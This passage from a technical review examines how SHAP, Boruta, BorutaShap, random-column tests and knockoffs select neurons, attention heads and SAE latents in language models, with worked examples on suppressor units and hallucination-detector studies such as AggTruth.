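The interventional definition fills in the missing units with values from other texts, called the background data, regardless of the known units' values: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The conditional definition averages only over values that occur together with the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Suppose neurons 812 and 813 are always high together, and 812 is known to be high on this text. The conditional definition fills in a high value for 813, while the interventional definition uses values from all the background texts, whether or not 813 is high in them.

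Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional expectations, then approximated it by assuming independent inputs, which gives the interventional version. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that Kernel SHAP estimates a different quantity from the one in SHAP's definition. The two versions agree when units are independent, but units in a layer are rarely independent.

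The word "interventional" can mislead readers who work on language models, because the intervention changes an entry in the activation table and reruns the probe, not the language model. Interventional SHAP therefore measures how much the probe relies on a unit. A high value is not evidence that the language model's output depends on that unit.

The difference is clearest when units are correlated. Suppose C is an exact duplicate of B, and the probe uses B but gives C no weight. The interventional version gives B the whole share, while the conditional version splits it equally between B and C, because knowing C is as good as knowing B. Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over which is right. Some want C to get credit because this can expose a proxy, such as neighbourhood standing in for race in a lending model. Others find it paradoxical to credit an input when changing it has no effect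 on the output. For ranking units, the conditional version is closer to all-relevant selection, but the interventional version describes the probe better.

A duplicate can also change the shares of other units, as Kumar and colleagues derive for the conditional version. In the earlier example, A and B each had a share of 0.375. Adding C to the table as a copy of B raises A's share to 0.417 and gives B and C 0.167 each. The probe's output is unchanged on every text, but A now has 2.5 times B's share. Dropping near-duplicate neurons before running SHAP can therefore change the ranking.

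Both versions are also hard to apply to a wide layer. The conditional version needs a model of how every group of units predicts the rest. Even under the strong assumption that activations are normally distributed, a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million variances and covariances to estimate, and the sentiment example has 6,920 sentences to estimate them from. The interventional version avoids this but gives the probe combinations of values that never occur together. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. Replacing only the third gives the model an input unlike its training data, where its output can be arbitrary. They also cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real data but looked fair in Kernel SHAP's explanations because they behaved differently on unrealistic inputs. A forest's output on a mixture of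 two texts' activations may be just as uninformative, even though a probe has no such hidden rule.

Kumar and colleagues report that Frye and others proposed using causal knowledge to calculate Shapley values. This version counts only the orders in which causes are added before their effects, so a redundant effect gets no credit. A table that combines several layers has a natural causal order, because earlier layers affect later ones. The method does not satisfy the symmetry axiom, and its results depend on how much causal knowledge the researcher supplies.

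TreeSHAP, Lundberg's fast method for decision trees, sends the text down each tree. At a split on a known unit, it follows the branch that the text's value selects. At a split on a missing unit, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. It does this for all groups together, without listing them. Kumar and colleagues class this as a conditional method, except that it cannot credit a unit that no tree uses, because the trees contain no information about that unit. A duplicate that the forest never uses therefore gets zero. TreeSHAP also has an interventional version, so "SHAP values from a random forest" can refer to either of two quantities.

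### The linear-probe formula

For a linear probe with intercept b and weights w_j, interventional SHAP reduces to a simple formula. Let μ_j be the background mean of unit j. When only the units in S are known, the expected score is

v(S) = b + Σ_{j in S} w_j·x_j + Σ_{j not in S} w_j·μ_j.

When unit i joins the group, w_i·x_i replaces w_i·μ_i and every other term stays the same. Its marginal contribution is the same for every group, so the average is too:

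φ_i = w_i · (x_i − μ_i).

If a neuron has weight 0.5, a mean activation of 2 and an activation of 3 on this review, it contributes 0.5 × (3 − 2) = +0.5 to the score. Lundberg and Lee state this formula for independent inputs and credit it to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The interventional version doesn't need independence because it ignores correlations. The shares are added to a base value of b + Σ w_j·μ_j. Lundberg and Lee print the base value as b, which is correct only when every input has a mean of zero. In a logistic probe, the formula applies to the score before it is converted into a probability.

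Averaging the absolute shares over texts gives the global ranking:

mean |φ_i| = |w_i| · mean |x_i − μ_i|.

For a linear probe, a unit's SHAP importance is the size of its weight times the spread of its activations. It adds no information beyond those two quantities, and it depends on how the training penalty distributes the weights. If 50 identical neurons carry sentiment, an L2 penalty gives each of them a fiftieth of the total weight, and all 50 may rank low. An L1 penalty can put all the weight on one neuron, which then ranks high while the other 49 get a SHAP value of exactly zero.

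The spread term also matters when units differ in how often they are active. Many researchers divide each column by its standard deviation before training the probe, but a rarely active unit can still get a lower global score than a common one with the same weight. A normally distributed neuron has a mean absolute deviation of about 0.80 standard deviations, while an SAE latent that equals 1 on 1% of texts and 0 on the rest has a mean absolute deviation of only 0.20 standard deviations. With the same weight, the latent gets a quarter of the neuron's global score. Yet on the texts where it is active, the latent lies almost ten standard deviations above its mean and can dominate the prediction. A researcher looking for rare latents should therefore check the largest local shares as well as the average.

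### Suppressor units

The formula shows how high SHAP can rank a suppressor, such as the noise reader in the first section. Let the signal s and the noise n be independent standard normal variables. Unit 1 is s + n, unit 2 is n, and the label is s. In a language model, s could be sentiment and n an unrelated topic that unit 1 also encodes because of superposition.

The best linear probe again has weights 1 and −1. On any text, the SHAP values are s + n for unit 1 and −n for unit 2. A normal variable with mean zero has a mean absolute value of about 0.80 times its standard deviation. The SHAP values have standard deviations of √2 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2, so the global scores are 1.13 and 0.80. Unit 2 gets 41% of the total although it is independent of the label.

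With more noise, the two scores become nearly equal. If unit 1 were s + 3n, the probe would need a weight of −3 on unit 2, and the scores would be 2.52 and 2.39. Unit 2 never scores higher than unit 1 in this two-unit setting, but it can score higher than other informative units. Suppose the original example had a third unit, equal to s plus independent noise of the same size. This unit would correlate with the label as strongly as unit 1 does, at 0.71. But its weight and SHAP value would be zero, because the first two units already determine the label. The ranking would therefore put unit 2, which is pure noise, second and unit 3, which is informative, last.

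The conditional version reduces the problem without removing it. Given unit 1 alone, the best estimate of s is half of unit 1's value. Unit 2 gets credit for correcting this estimate. With only the first two units in the table, the shares are (3s + n)/4 and (s − n)/4, and the global scores are 0.63 and 0.28.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proved the general result for a label of −1 or 1 and normally distributed noise. Both versions of SHAP give the suppressor a nonzero value whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated. Permutation importance does the same, so standard Boruta is also affected. In an earlier benchmark with 64 inputs, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular explanation methods performed poorly when suppressors were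 present.

Wilming and colleagues also describe a remedy that Haufe and others proposed in 2014. It replaces each weight with the covariance between that unit and the probe's output, called the activation pattern. In the three-unit example, the patterns are 1, 0 and 1, which separates the informative units from the noise. The pattern takes little computation because it needs only the table and the probe's predictions. However, it measures association one unit at a time, so it can miss units that matter only in combination.

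Changing the payoff can also help, depending on how it is computed. An older use of Shapley values in regression divides R², the share of the label's variance that a model explains. Wilming and colleagues show that the suppressor gets zero if the researcher computes every group's R² from the weights of one full model, but not if the researcher trains a new model for each group, as the method originally required. With retraining, unit 1 in the two-unit example explains half the variance alone, unit 2 alone explains none, and both together explain all of it, so unit 2's share is 0.25.

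Unit 2's high score correctly measures how much the probe relies on it, but it would be a mistake to call unit 2 a sentiment neuron. Listing each unit's correlation with the label next to its SHAP score would catch most such cases, because a unit with a high score and no correlation must be either a suppressor or part of an interaction.

### BorutaShap

BorutaShap is a Python package that runs Boruta's shadow test with mean absolute SHAP values as the scores. According to PyPI's *Boruta-Shap*, the default model is a random forest, but users can substitute gradient-boosted trees, where each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

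SHAP has advantages over permutation importance. It needs no random shuffling at the scoring stage, so the same forest and texts always produce the same TreeSHAP scores. It also shows the direction of each unit's effect on each text, so a researcher can see whether a confirmed neuron raises the predicted sentiment when active, lowers it, or does either depending on other units.

The BorutaShap documentation claims that the package is faster and selects better feature subsets than permutation importance, but gives no comparison to support this. TreeSHAP's running time grows in proportion to the number of examples. To reduce it, BorutaShap can score a subsample that passes a statistical test of similarity to the full dataset. The documentation says this cuts running time by up to 80%. The test compares anomaly scores, which measure how unusual each row is, so a subsample could pass and still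 contain few of the texts on which a rare SAE latent is active.

Most of Boruta's weaknesses remain in BorutaShap, because they come from the shadows and the repeated use of one sample. A null unit that happens to align with the labels in that sample still does so in every run. Shuffling tokens from the same review still makes the shadows too weak. A suppressor such as unit 2 can still beat every shadow, because shuffling it breaks the link to unit 1 that makes it useful.

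SHAP also gives a positive score to any unit that an overfitted probe has learned to use. SHAP doesn't use the labels, and its absolute value counts a push towards the wrong answer as much as a push towards the right one. Boruta's default score, permutation importance, largely avoids this problem because it is based on accuracy on rows that a tree did not train on.

If a researcher fits a linear probe by ordinary least squares to 6,920 texts and 4,096 independent null units, the probe will explain about 59% of the label's variance in the training data by chance alone (4,096/6,919). SHAP divides these spurious predictions among the units, and every unit gets a positive mean absolute score. On new texts, permutation importance would be about zero on average, because shuffling a null unit replaces one meaningless contribution with another.

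Computing SHAP on held-out texts is a partial remedy. It should help with a forest, because about 63% of the trees were trained on any given training row, which makes predictions for that row unusually extreme. It makes almost no difference for a linear probe, whose scores depend only on the weights and how much each unit's activation varies. The PyPI package *Boruta-Shap-Plus*, an updated fork of the original package, lets users score a separate test set and choose its size.

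The shadows provide another safeguard because the model overfits to them too, so their scores rise along with those of the null units. This keeps the comparison roughly fair, but the higher threshold makes weak informative units harder to confirm. A BorutaShap result is therefore more trustworthy than a SHAP ranking alone from the same overfitted model, because the ranking has no reference point for judging a positive score.

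The choice of model can also turn an all-relevant search into something closer to a minimal one. Ohashi, Ihara and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning analysis and risk prediction of weather-sensitive mortality*, used BorutaShap with gradient-boosted trees to study summer deaths in Japan. A separate statistical analysis had suggested that hot days affected deaths from heart disease in Tokyo for about a week. The 37 candidate features were mostly weather readings from the same and earlier days. BorutaShap kept three: the day's maximum temperature, the maximum two days before, and a measure of accumulated heat. Temperatures on neighbouring days are strongly correlated, and a boosted model gains little from a second reading once the first has explained the same deaths. The rejected days may therefore still be relevant. BorutaShap could drop near-duplicate neurons from a list in the same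 way.

### Objections to Shapley values as selection scores

Several statisticians and computer scientists argue that Shapley values are the wrong basis for choosing variables. Fryer and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that the axioms behind Shapley values can conflict with the goals of feature selection. The formula averages a variable's contribution over every possible group of other variables, including groups that nobody would choose.

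Averaging can rank a proxy above the units it stands in for. Let A and B be independent units with variance 1, let the label be A + B, and let C be the label plus noise with variance 0.5. If the payoff is the share of the label's variance that the best linear probe explains, A and B explain 50% each and 100% together, while C alone explains 80%. C's Shapley value is 0.38, and A and B get 0.31 each. Picking the top two units therefore gives C and either A or B, which together explain only 83%. C ranks first because it raises the payoff of groups that lack A or B, even though it adds nothing once both are present.

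This objection is strong for anyone who wants the smallest good set, but much weaker for all-relevant selection, where C belongs on the list. Suppose v(S) is the amount of information that the units in S carry about the label. Adding a unit never reduces this amount, so a unit's Shapley value is positive exactly when it adds information to at least one group, which is the definition of relevance that Kursa and Rudnicki use. In this ideal game, Shapley values perfectly separate relevant units from null ones, but their sizes are still a poor guide to choosing a small set.

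SHAP on a trained probe defines a different game, in which the payoff is the output of a single probe that is not retrained for each group. SAGE is the practical method closest to the ideal, and it divides the reduction in a model's prediction error instead of the prediction itself. However, *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that Shapley values can still give nonzero importance to irrelevant covariates, which undermines their use for selection. C in the example above is such a variable under a minimal definition of relevance.

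Another criticism concerns the axioms. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no clear reason why importance should depend on all submodels, or why it should be additive when inputs interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. For a linear probe, it means the score is 7.2 higher than it would be if the unit had its average value. For a forest, the number is an average over many hypothetical groups of units and has no such simple interpretation.

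*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a general framework for explanation methods, points out that methods that return a set of inputs can satisfy conditions similar to symmetry and dummy, but do not seem to have counterparts to efficiency and additivity. The remaining conditions do not single out one method, so the proof that Shapley values are unique gives no reason to prefer them for choosing a set of units. Researchers have to judge Shapley values by how well they select units.

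Kumar and colleagues show that additivity can lead SHAP to credit interacting inputs equally, whatever their values. If a model multiplies independent inputs centred at zero, its expected output is zero unless every input is known. Each input therefore gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one is 10 and another is 0.1. This result is defensible because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero, but it means that SHAP cannot rank the units in such a model. Linear probes have no interactions, so this objection applies only to forests and neural-network probes.

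Their simplest example, about using SHAP to guide changes, is the function f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² with a standard normal input x. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the input gets a SHAP value of +2. The output is already at its maximum there, so any change to x lowers it, although the positive value might suggest increasing x. A SHAP value compares the current input with the background, while steering moves away from the current input. A positive share therefore does not show which way to steer a unit, even if the goal is only to change the probe's output.

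A common reply to all these criticisms is that attribution and selection measure different things, and that SHAP is only meant for attribution. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, pointing out that earlier work justified Shapley values by promising that an input with no influence on a prediction would get zero. It argues that there are counterexamples under a logical definition of relevance. The reply is still reasonable when a researcher presents SHAP as a description of one probe, but not when they use the ranking to decide which units encode a property, because that is selection.

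### SHAP rankings of internal units

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for neurons that respond to a single concept and used SHAP as a baseline. Knauer and Rodner studied TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, and gave it records from a hospital emergency department. The concepts were diagnostic codes, such as the code for transport accidents. TabPFN's 12 layers have 192 neurons each, 2,304 in total.

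The paper's own method gave every neuron-concept pair two scores, surprisal and selectivity. Surprisal is high when few other neurons share as much information with the concept. Selectivity is the neuron's surprisal for that concept divided by its total surprisal over all concepts. The SHAP baseline trained one linear classifier per concept on the neurons and picked the neuron with the largest mean absolute interventional SHAP value. According to the paper, this gives the same result as several gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, when the inputs are centred. Another baseline trained a separate classifier on each neuron and picked the best one.

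The search found pairs that beat both baselines on surprisal and selectivity. This comparison provides little evidence about SHAP, because the search tried every pair and chose the winners by the same two measures used in the comparison. The linear-probe formula also predicts a gap. SHAP picks a neuron with a large weight in a joint classifier, where correlated neurons share the weight and suppressors can receive it, while surprisal measures each neuron's own association with the concept.

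Few neurons were selective by any method. The best pair for predicting intensive-care transfers had a selectivity of 0.73 out of 1, and the best pairs were statistically significant in only two of four prediction tasks. The significance test assumes that scores are independent across neurons, which is doubtful in a trained network. The search and the baselines measure association or how much a probe relies on a neuron, so they don't show whether TabPFN uses the selected neurons.

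SHAP sometimes finds no unit that is much more important than the rest. In *The power of context*, Bakowski (2026) trained a random forest to tell whether Hindi words came from Sanskrit or from Persian and Arabic. The inputs were word2vec embeddings, lists of 200 numbers that a small network learns from the words around each word. The forest classified about 88% of held-out words correctly, but the SHAP values of even the most important dimension ranged only from −0.10 to +0.06. Bakowski concludes that the predictive information is spread fairly evenly over the dimensions. It could also lie along a single direction not aligned with any of them. Word2vec compares words through dot products, which stay the same when the whole space rotates, so its individual axes have no special meaning. SHAP on the original dimensions cannot distinguish these two cases, and the same applies to the dimensions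 of a residual stream.

Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, provide the clearest evidence that a unit's SHAP score depends on which other units are in the table. They trained random forests to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. The inputs were the model's hidden units at the last token of the answer, plus a few features of its output. For multiple-choice questions, the output features were the probabilities of the four options, sorted by size, and their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

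They gave the forest one of three sets of hidden units: the 300 in one middle layer most correlated with correctness, all 4,096 from that layer, or 20,480 from five layers. The table gives mean absolute TreeSHAP values on test questions. Mistral-7B, a mid-sized language model, answered the questions, which come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Hidden units offered | Five output features, range | Five output features, sum | Highest hidden unit |
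|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.018–0.052 | 0.172 | 0.0049 |
| 4,096 | 0.008–0.011 | 0.050 | 0.0033 |
| 20,480 | 0.0014–0.0026 | 0.011 | 0.0015 |

The output features' combined score fell by a factor of almost 16, although the features and the prediction task stayed the same. In the widest table, one hidden unit ranked above one of the output features. The drop probably has two causes. First, the model computes its output from these layers, so the hidden units contain much of the same information and can receive part of the score. Second, if each split considers only a random subset of the 20,485 columns, the five output features will rarely be available. Mean absolute SHAP scores are therefore not comparable between tables of different widths, and a threshold such as 0.01 does not mean the same thing in each.

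The output features also show how redundancy can lower the rank of an informative column. The four probabilities add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth, and the entropy is calculated from all four. When Mistral answered questions from SWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning, one output feature ranked first among 305 columns and another ranked 84th. The low rank may only mean that the other four features already contained the same information.

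Ha and Vo wanted to build a probe that still works on a new kind of question. Adding output features often helped. For a probe trained on Llama2-7B's answers to TriviaQA's trivia questions and tested on reading comprehension, adding them raised accuracy from 59.6% to 70.9%. Ha and Vo expected the gains to shrink as the number of hidden units rose from 300 to 4,096 to 20,480, matching the order of the SHAP scores in the table. The gains followed this order in 24 of 36 comparisons between datasets, but in only three of nine for the multiple-choice tests with Llama2-7B.

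## Attention heads for hallucination detection: selection against a random feature

Boruta gets its threshold from one shuffled copy of every unit. Using a single column of random numbers as the threshold takes much less computation. A unit passes if a probe gives it more weight than it gives the random column. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz et al., 2025) used this test to choose attention heads for a detector of contextual hallucinations, which are statements in a model's answer that the passage supplied with the question does not support.

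### From attention maps to columns

When a transformer writes a token, each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. The simplest AggTruth feature, Sum, adds up the weight a head puts on the passage. If a head gives the tokens of a three-token passage weights of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.07, its Sum is 0.20. Matys and colleagues assume that a model is more factual when it attends more to the passage.

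Three alternative features describe the pattern of attention rather than its amount. CosSim is the head's average similarity to the other heads in its layer, Entropy measures how widely the head spreads its attention over the passage, and JS-Div measures how far the head's distribution is from the layer's average. Each table uses one of the four features, so each head supplies one column. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini each have 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 columns, and Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers of 16 heads, which gives 672. Matys and colleagues propose another column for the passage's share of the total text, because attention to the passage falls as the answer gets longer.

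Each row is a window of eight consecutive answer tokens, with the head's values averaged over the window. The window moves forward one token at a time. GPT-4o labelled the tokens, and a window counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one hallucinated token. A human expert labelled 75 samples as a check, and agreement with GPT-4o was 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

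The models answered 1,535 questions from Natural Questions and 896 from HotPotQA, and summarised 1,000 news articles from each of CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. One detector was trained on Natural Questions, then tested on the same task with HotPotQA and on transfer to summarisation with both sets of summaries. Another was trained on CNN/Daily Mail, then tested on the same task with XSum and on transfer to question answering with both sets of questions.

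### The selector

The random-feature selector has four steps.

1. Append a column of random values to the table.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts hallucination from all the columns.
3. Accept every head whose coefficient is larger in absolute value than the random column's.
4. Repeat this n times, and keep the heads accepted at least k times.

The published results use n = 3, with k from 1 to 3. A variant uses only positive coefficients. Matys and colleagues call the selector a simplified version of Boruta. It replaces the random forest with logistic regression and drops the binomial test. It also uses a single random column instead of a shadow feature for each head, which greatly lowers the threshold.

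If a head is null and its coefficient comes from the same distribution as the random column's, it passes a single run half the time. Its coefficient barely changes between runs, because the texts stay the same and only the random column is new. To pass all three runs, its coefficient must be larger than those of all three random columns, which happens one time in four. In general, a null head passes at least k of n runs with probability (n − k + 1)/(n + 1). For n = 3, this is 75% for k = 1, 50% for k = 2 and 25% for k = 3.

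Even the strictest of these rules would keep about 256 of 1,024 null heads, whereas only about one would beat the best shadow in Boruta's first run. Reducing the pass rate for null heads to 1% would require 99 runs and keeping only the heads accepted in every run.

As with Boruta, more runs would not show whether the selection holds for other texts. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses a similar counting rule, keeping dimensions that have nonzero weights in at least 80% of 15 sparse probes. It chooses the sample size and penalty partly by how well the selections from different draws agree, which is more useful than repeating the selection on the same texts.

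### Why a random column is easy to beat

The real pass rate for null heads is probably higher still, because their coefficients tend to be larger than the random column's. If both coefficients are normally distributed around zero and the head's coefficient is typically r times as large, the head beats the random column in a single run with probability (2/π)·arctan(r). This is 50% for r = 1, 80% for r = 3 and 94% for r = 10. Scale, correlation and overlapping windows can raise r.

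A coefficient measures the effect of a one-unit change in a column, so a column with a smaller spread needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect. Matys and colleagues rescale their classifier's features to run from 0 to 1, which equalises the columns' ranges but not their spreads. Random values distributed uniformly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29. A head that usually puts little attention on the passage, with occasional spikes, might have a standard deviation of 0.1, so its coefficient would need to be 2.9 times as large to have the same effect.

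The distribution of the random numbers also affects the threshold. Normally distributed values, rescaled over 10,000 rows, would have a standard deviation of only about 0.13 and would set a higher threshold. Matys and colleagues describe the values only as random.

Dividing every column by its standard deviation solves this problem. *HalluTracer* (2026), a later detector, standardises each head before fitting its probe, and *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) weights each head by the difference between its class averages, divided by its spread. Shuffled copies of the heads would also work, because each copy has the same spread as its original.

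Correlation also inflates the heads' coefficients. Matys and colleagues found that the heads were highly correlated with one another. If the other heads explain 90% of a null head's variance, its coefficient in an unpenalised linear probe is typically about 3.2 times (√10) as large as that of an uncorrelated column with the same spread. The random column is uncorrelated with the heads, so its coefficient stays small. A penalty on large weights reduces this difference.

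Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, and all windows from one answer share a passage, while the random column takes a new value in every row. As with tokens from one review, a head unrelated to the label therefore has a larger chance correlation with it than the random column does. Drawing one random value per answer would make the comparison fairer.

These problems may partly explain why the selector removes so few heads. The version that allows both signs with k = 1 or 2 kept between 87% and 97% of the heads in the results that list it. Another reason may be that many of those heads are informative, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

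### Heads kept, detection and transfer

Matys and colleagues compared the random-feature test with three other selectors. The lasso keeps heads with a nonzero weight under an L1 penalty. The correlation selector keeps a chosen share of the heads whose Spearman (rank) correlation with the label is significant at p = 0.001, or those whose correlation is more than half the highest. The class-ratio selector divides each head's median value in one class by its median in the other, and keeps the heads with the highest and lowest ratios.

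They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a hallucinated window gets a higher score than a supported one (chance is 0.5). They also computed a "gap", the percentage by which a method falls short of the best AUROC on each test set, averaged over the three test sets. The table gives the transfer AUROC, averaged here over the two datasets of the task that the detector did not train on. It compares all heads with the lowest-gap selection and with the smallest selection reported. Percentages are the share of heads kept.

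| Model | Trained on | All heads | Lowest gap | Smallest selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Questions | 0.640 | 0.690 (random feature, 48%) | 0.689 (class ratio, 20%) |
| Llama-2-7B | Summaries | 0.691 | 0.692 (correlation, 96%) | 0.666 (random feature, positive only, 46%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions | 0.704 | 0.706 (random feature, 97%) | 0.697 (lasso, 19%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries | 0.810 | 0.810 (random feature, 87%) | 0.809 (random feature, positive only, 43%) |
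| Phi-3.5-mini | Questions | 0.642 | 0.661 (correlation, 77%) | 0.662 (class ratio, 20%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Summaries | 0.669 | 0.669 (random feature, 95%) | 0.673 (correlation, 31%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | Questions | 0.614 | 0.617 (class ratio, 50%) | 0.609 (correlation, 20%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | Summaries | 0.635 | 0.671 (correlation, 50%) | 0.687 (correlation, 10%) |

Selection clearly helped transfer in three of the eight settings. In the other five, the selection with the lowest gap changed the score by less than 0.005. The more consistent result is that detection doesn't need most heads, since 10–20% of the heads often did about as well as the full set. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026), which ranks heads by how much two distributions differ, also dropped the lowest-ranked heads without hurting its detector.

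Selecting heads that improve detection on the training task does not always improve it on other tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, with training on questions, using the 19% of heads selected by the lasso raised AUROC on HotPotQA from 0.844 to 0.856 but slightly lowered it on summaries. For Phi-3.5-mini, using the 20% selected by the class-ratio method lowered the same-task score from 0.715 to 0.659 but raised the transfer score.

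The results don't establish which selector is best. They list only the smallest selections and those with the best test-set scores in each setting. They include at least 13 selector settings, so the top scorer probably benefited from some luck. Matys and colleagues suggest trying the correlation selector first, with the random-feature test as an alternative.

A random subset of heads, the same size as the selected set, would be a useful control. *HalluTracer* includes this baseline on the grounds that random heads should do nearly as well as top-ranked ones if the heads are largely redundant. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), on medical hallucinations, also tests random sets of neurons alongside top-ranked ones.

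This control matters most for the positive-only rule. That rule probably also produced the 48% selection for Llama-2-7B, which the paper labels as positive-only in one table but not in another. A positive coefficient means more attention to the passage predicts hallucination when the other heads are held fixed. Yet in most models and datasets, Matys and colleagues found that heads generally attended more to the passage in supported windows. Many of the selected heads may therefore have coefficients whose sign is the opposite of their individual association with the label, as can happen when columns are correlated. The final classifier then fits new weights, so the rule may work simply because it keeps about half of a redundant set of heads.

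AggTruth transferred better than the older detectors in most comparisons. For Llama-2-7B, a classifier trained on questions using the hidden state at layer 24 had an AUROC of 0.945 in cross-validation but only 0.63 on summaries, compared with 0.69 for AggTruth Sum. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found a larger drop, to almost chance, when detectors built on internal activations were tested outside their training data. AggTruth's transfer scores, mostly between 0.6 and 0.75, are better than chance but too low for reliable detection.

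### The same test on sentence embeddings

An earlier study, *QiBERT* (Ferreira-Saraiva, Pirola and colleagues, 2023), used the random-column test with a different model and got almost the opposite result. It classified chat messages from Portuguese secondary-school students as on or off the topic of racism and stereotypes. SBERT, a version of BERT that produces one vector per sentence, turned each message into 768 numbers. The study then added a random column, trained XGBoost (a boosted-tree method) and removed every dimension less important than the random column. Across 1,000 simulations, the test removed about 85% of the dimensions on average.

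Classification performance hardly changed after the reduction. The best classifier, a support vector machine, had an average F1 score of 0.956 with all 768 dimensions and 0.955 with the reduced set. The data consisted of 790 messages, half of them on topic, on which all three annotators agreed.

The different probes probably explain much of the contrast with AggTruth. Logistic regression gives almost every correlated head some weight, so most heads rank above a random column. Boosted trees tend to pass over redundant columns, as in the study of summer deaths in Japan, and with so few messages they can also fit chance patterns in the random column. A dimension can therefore rank below the random column even though it carries information about the topic. The same threshold gave a nearly complete list in AggTruth and something closer to a minimal set in the other study.

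Ferreira-Saraiva and colleagues wanted a smaller classifier, and the reduction worked for that purpose. But they report the average share of dimensions removed, not which dimensions were kept in most simulations, and they did not compare the kept dimensions with about 115 chosen at random. The result therefore shows that the embedding is redundant, but not which dimensions encode the topic.

### Full Boruta on language-model units

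Matys and colleagues also ran the original Boruta algorithm on the attention heads. It took much longer because it needed more iterations, and they call the results "comparable" but give no figures. This appears to be the only published run of full Boruta or BorutaShap on a language model's neurons, heads or latents. They did not intervene on the selected heads to test them.

The two methods could detect hallucinations comparably well with different heads, since quite different subsets performed about equally well in the table. It would have helped to know how many heads Boruta confirmed, because its threshold is much stricter.

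*Few-shot learning for inference in medical imaging with subspace feature representations* applied Boruta to another kind of network, selecting from 512 image features on 14 medical datasets. Classification was generally worse with the selected features than with new features built by combining the original ones. One would expect this if the information lies along directions that no single feature matches.

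### Why better detection does not identify a cause

Removing a head from the table changes only the classifier, because the language model had already written every answer. A smaller classifier has fewer weights to overfit, so detection can improve even if the discarded heads strongly affect what the model writes. The retained heads may also have no effect on the answers.

The timing of the measurements makes it even harder to read the attention patterns as causes of hallucination. A model computes its attention for a step before it picks that step's token, so Matys and colleagues describe each token by the attention map from the following step, when the token can influence the map. This is sensible for detection, but some of the signal then arises after the error. Once the model has written an unsupported name, its heads may attend to that name instead of the passage, in which case the hallucination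 would cause the attention pattern.

A head's attention and the model's errors could also both depend on a third factor, such as position in the answer. Attention to the passage falls as the answer grows, so if errors are more common near the end, attention in almost every head will be associated with them. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) found a similarly broad association in MiniGPT-4, a model that describes images. Every head attended significantly more to the image when the model named a real object than when it named a hallucinated one, so this difference alone can't show which heads cause hallucinations.

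Attention weights are also an incomplete measure of what a head does. A head applies its weights to value vectors, which are computed from the attended tokens. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) points out that a token with a small value vector has little influence even when it attracts a lot of attention. AggTruth's features use only the weights, so two heads with the same entry in the table can have very different effects on the model.

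Binkowski and colleagues built their own detector from the largest average amounts of attention that tokens receive in each head. An L1 probe kept only 1–4% of these features, for example 38 of 6,720 for Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems. SHAP distributed importance across more features, but its top-ranked ones largely overlapped with the probe's. This overlap is weak confirmation, because SHAP scores for a logistic probe are its weights multiplied by the features' spread. Binkowski and colleagues describe the signal as correlational and propose ablating heads to test whether it has a causal role.

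*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) selected neurons with an L1 probe and then intervened on them. Suppressing the selected neurons as a group changed the model's accuracy more than random baselines did. However, the probe had picked representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected on all three question-answering datasets. The intervention is therefore evidence that the group has a causal role, but not that these particular neurons are where hallucination is encoded.

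## Sentiment latents in Pythia: selection with knockoffs

Under the right conditions, knockoffs can control the share of null units in the final list, which neither Boruta nor the random-column test does. A knockoff is a synthetic column that competes with one real unit, as a shadow feature does, but keeps that unit's correlations with the rest of the table. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used knockoffs to choose SAE latents connected with sentiment in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

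*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced the method for linear models with at least as many examples as variables. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) extended it to any number of variables with Model-X knockoffs, which require the joint distribution of the units but no assumption about how the units relate to the label.

### The swap condition

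Knockoffs test conditional relevance, so a unit is null if the label is independent of it given all the other units. This test is stricter than Boruta's, which also looks for weakly relevant units.

The units are X_1 to X_p, and their knockoffs are X*_1 to X*_p. Under the swap condition, swapping any set of units with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all 2p columns unchanged. With three units, for example, (X_1, X_2, X_3, X*_1, X*_2, X*_3) must have the same distribution as (X_1, X*_2, X*_3, X*_1, X_2, X_3). The knockoffs must also carry no information about the label beyond what the units carry. This always holds if the researcher generates them without looking at the labels.

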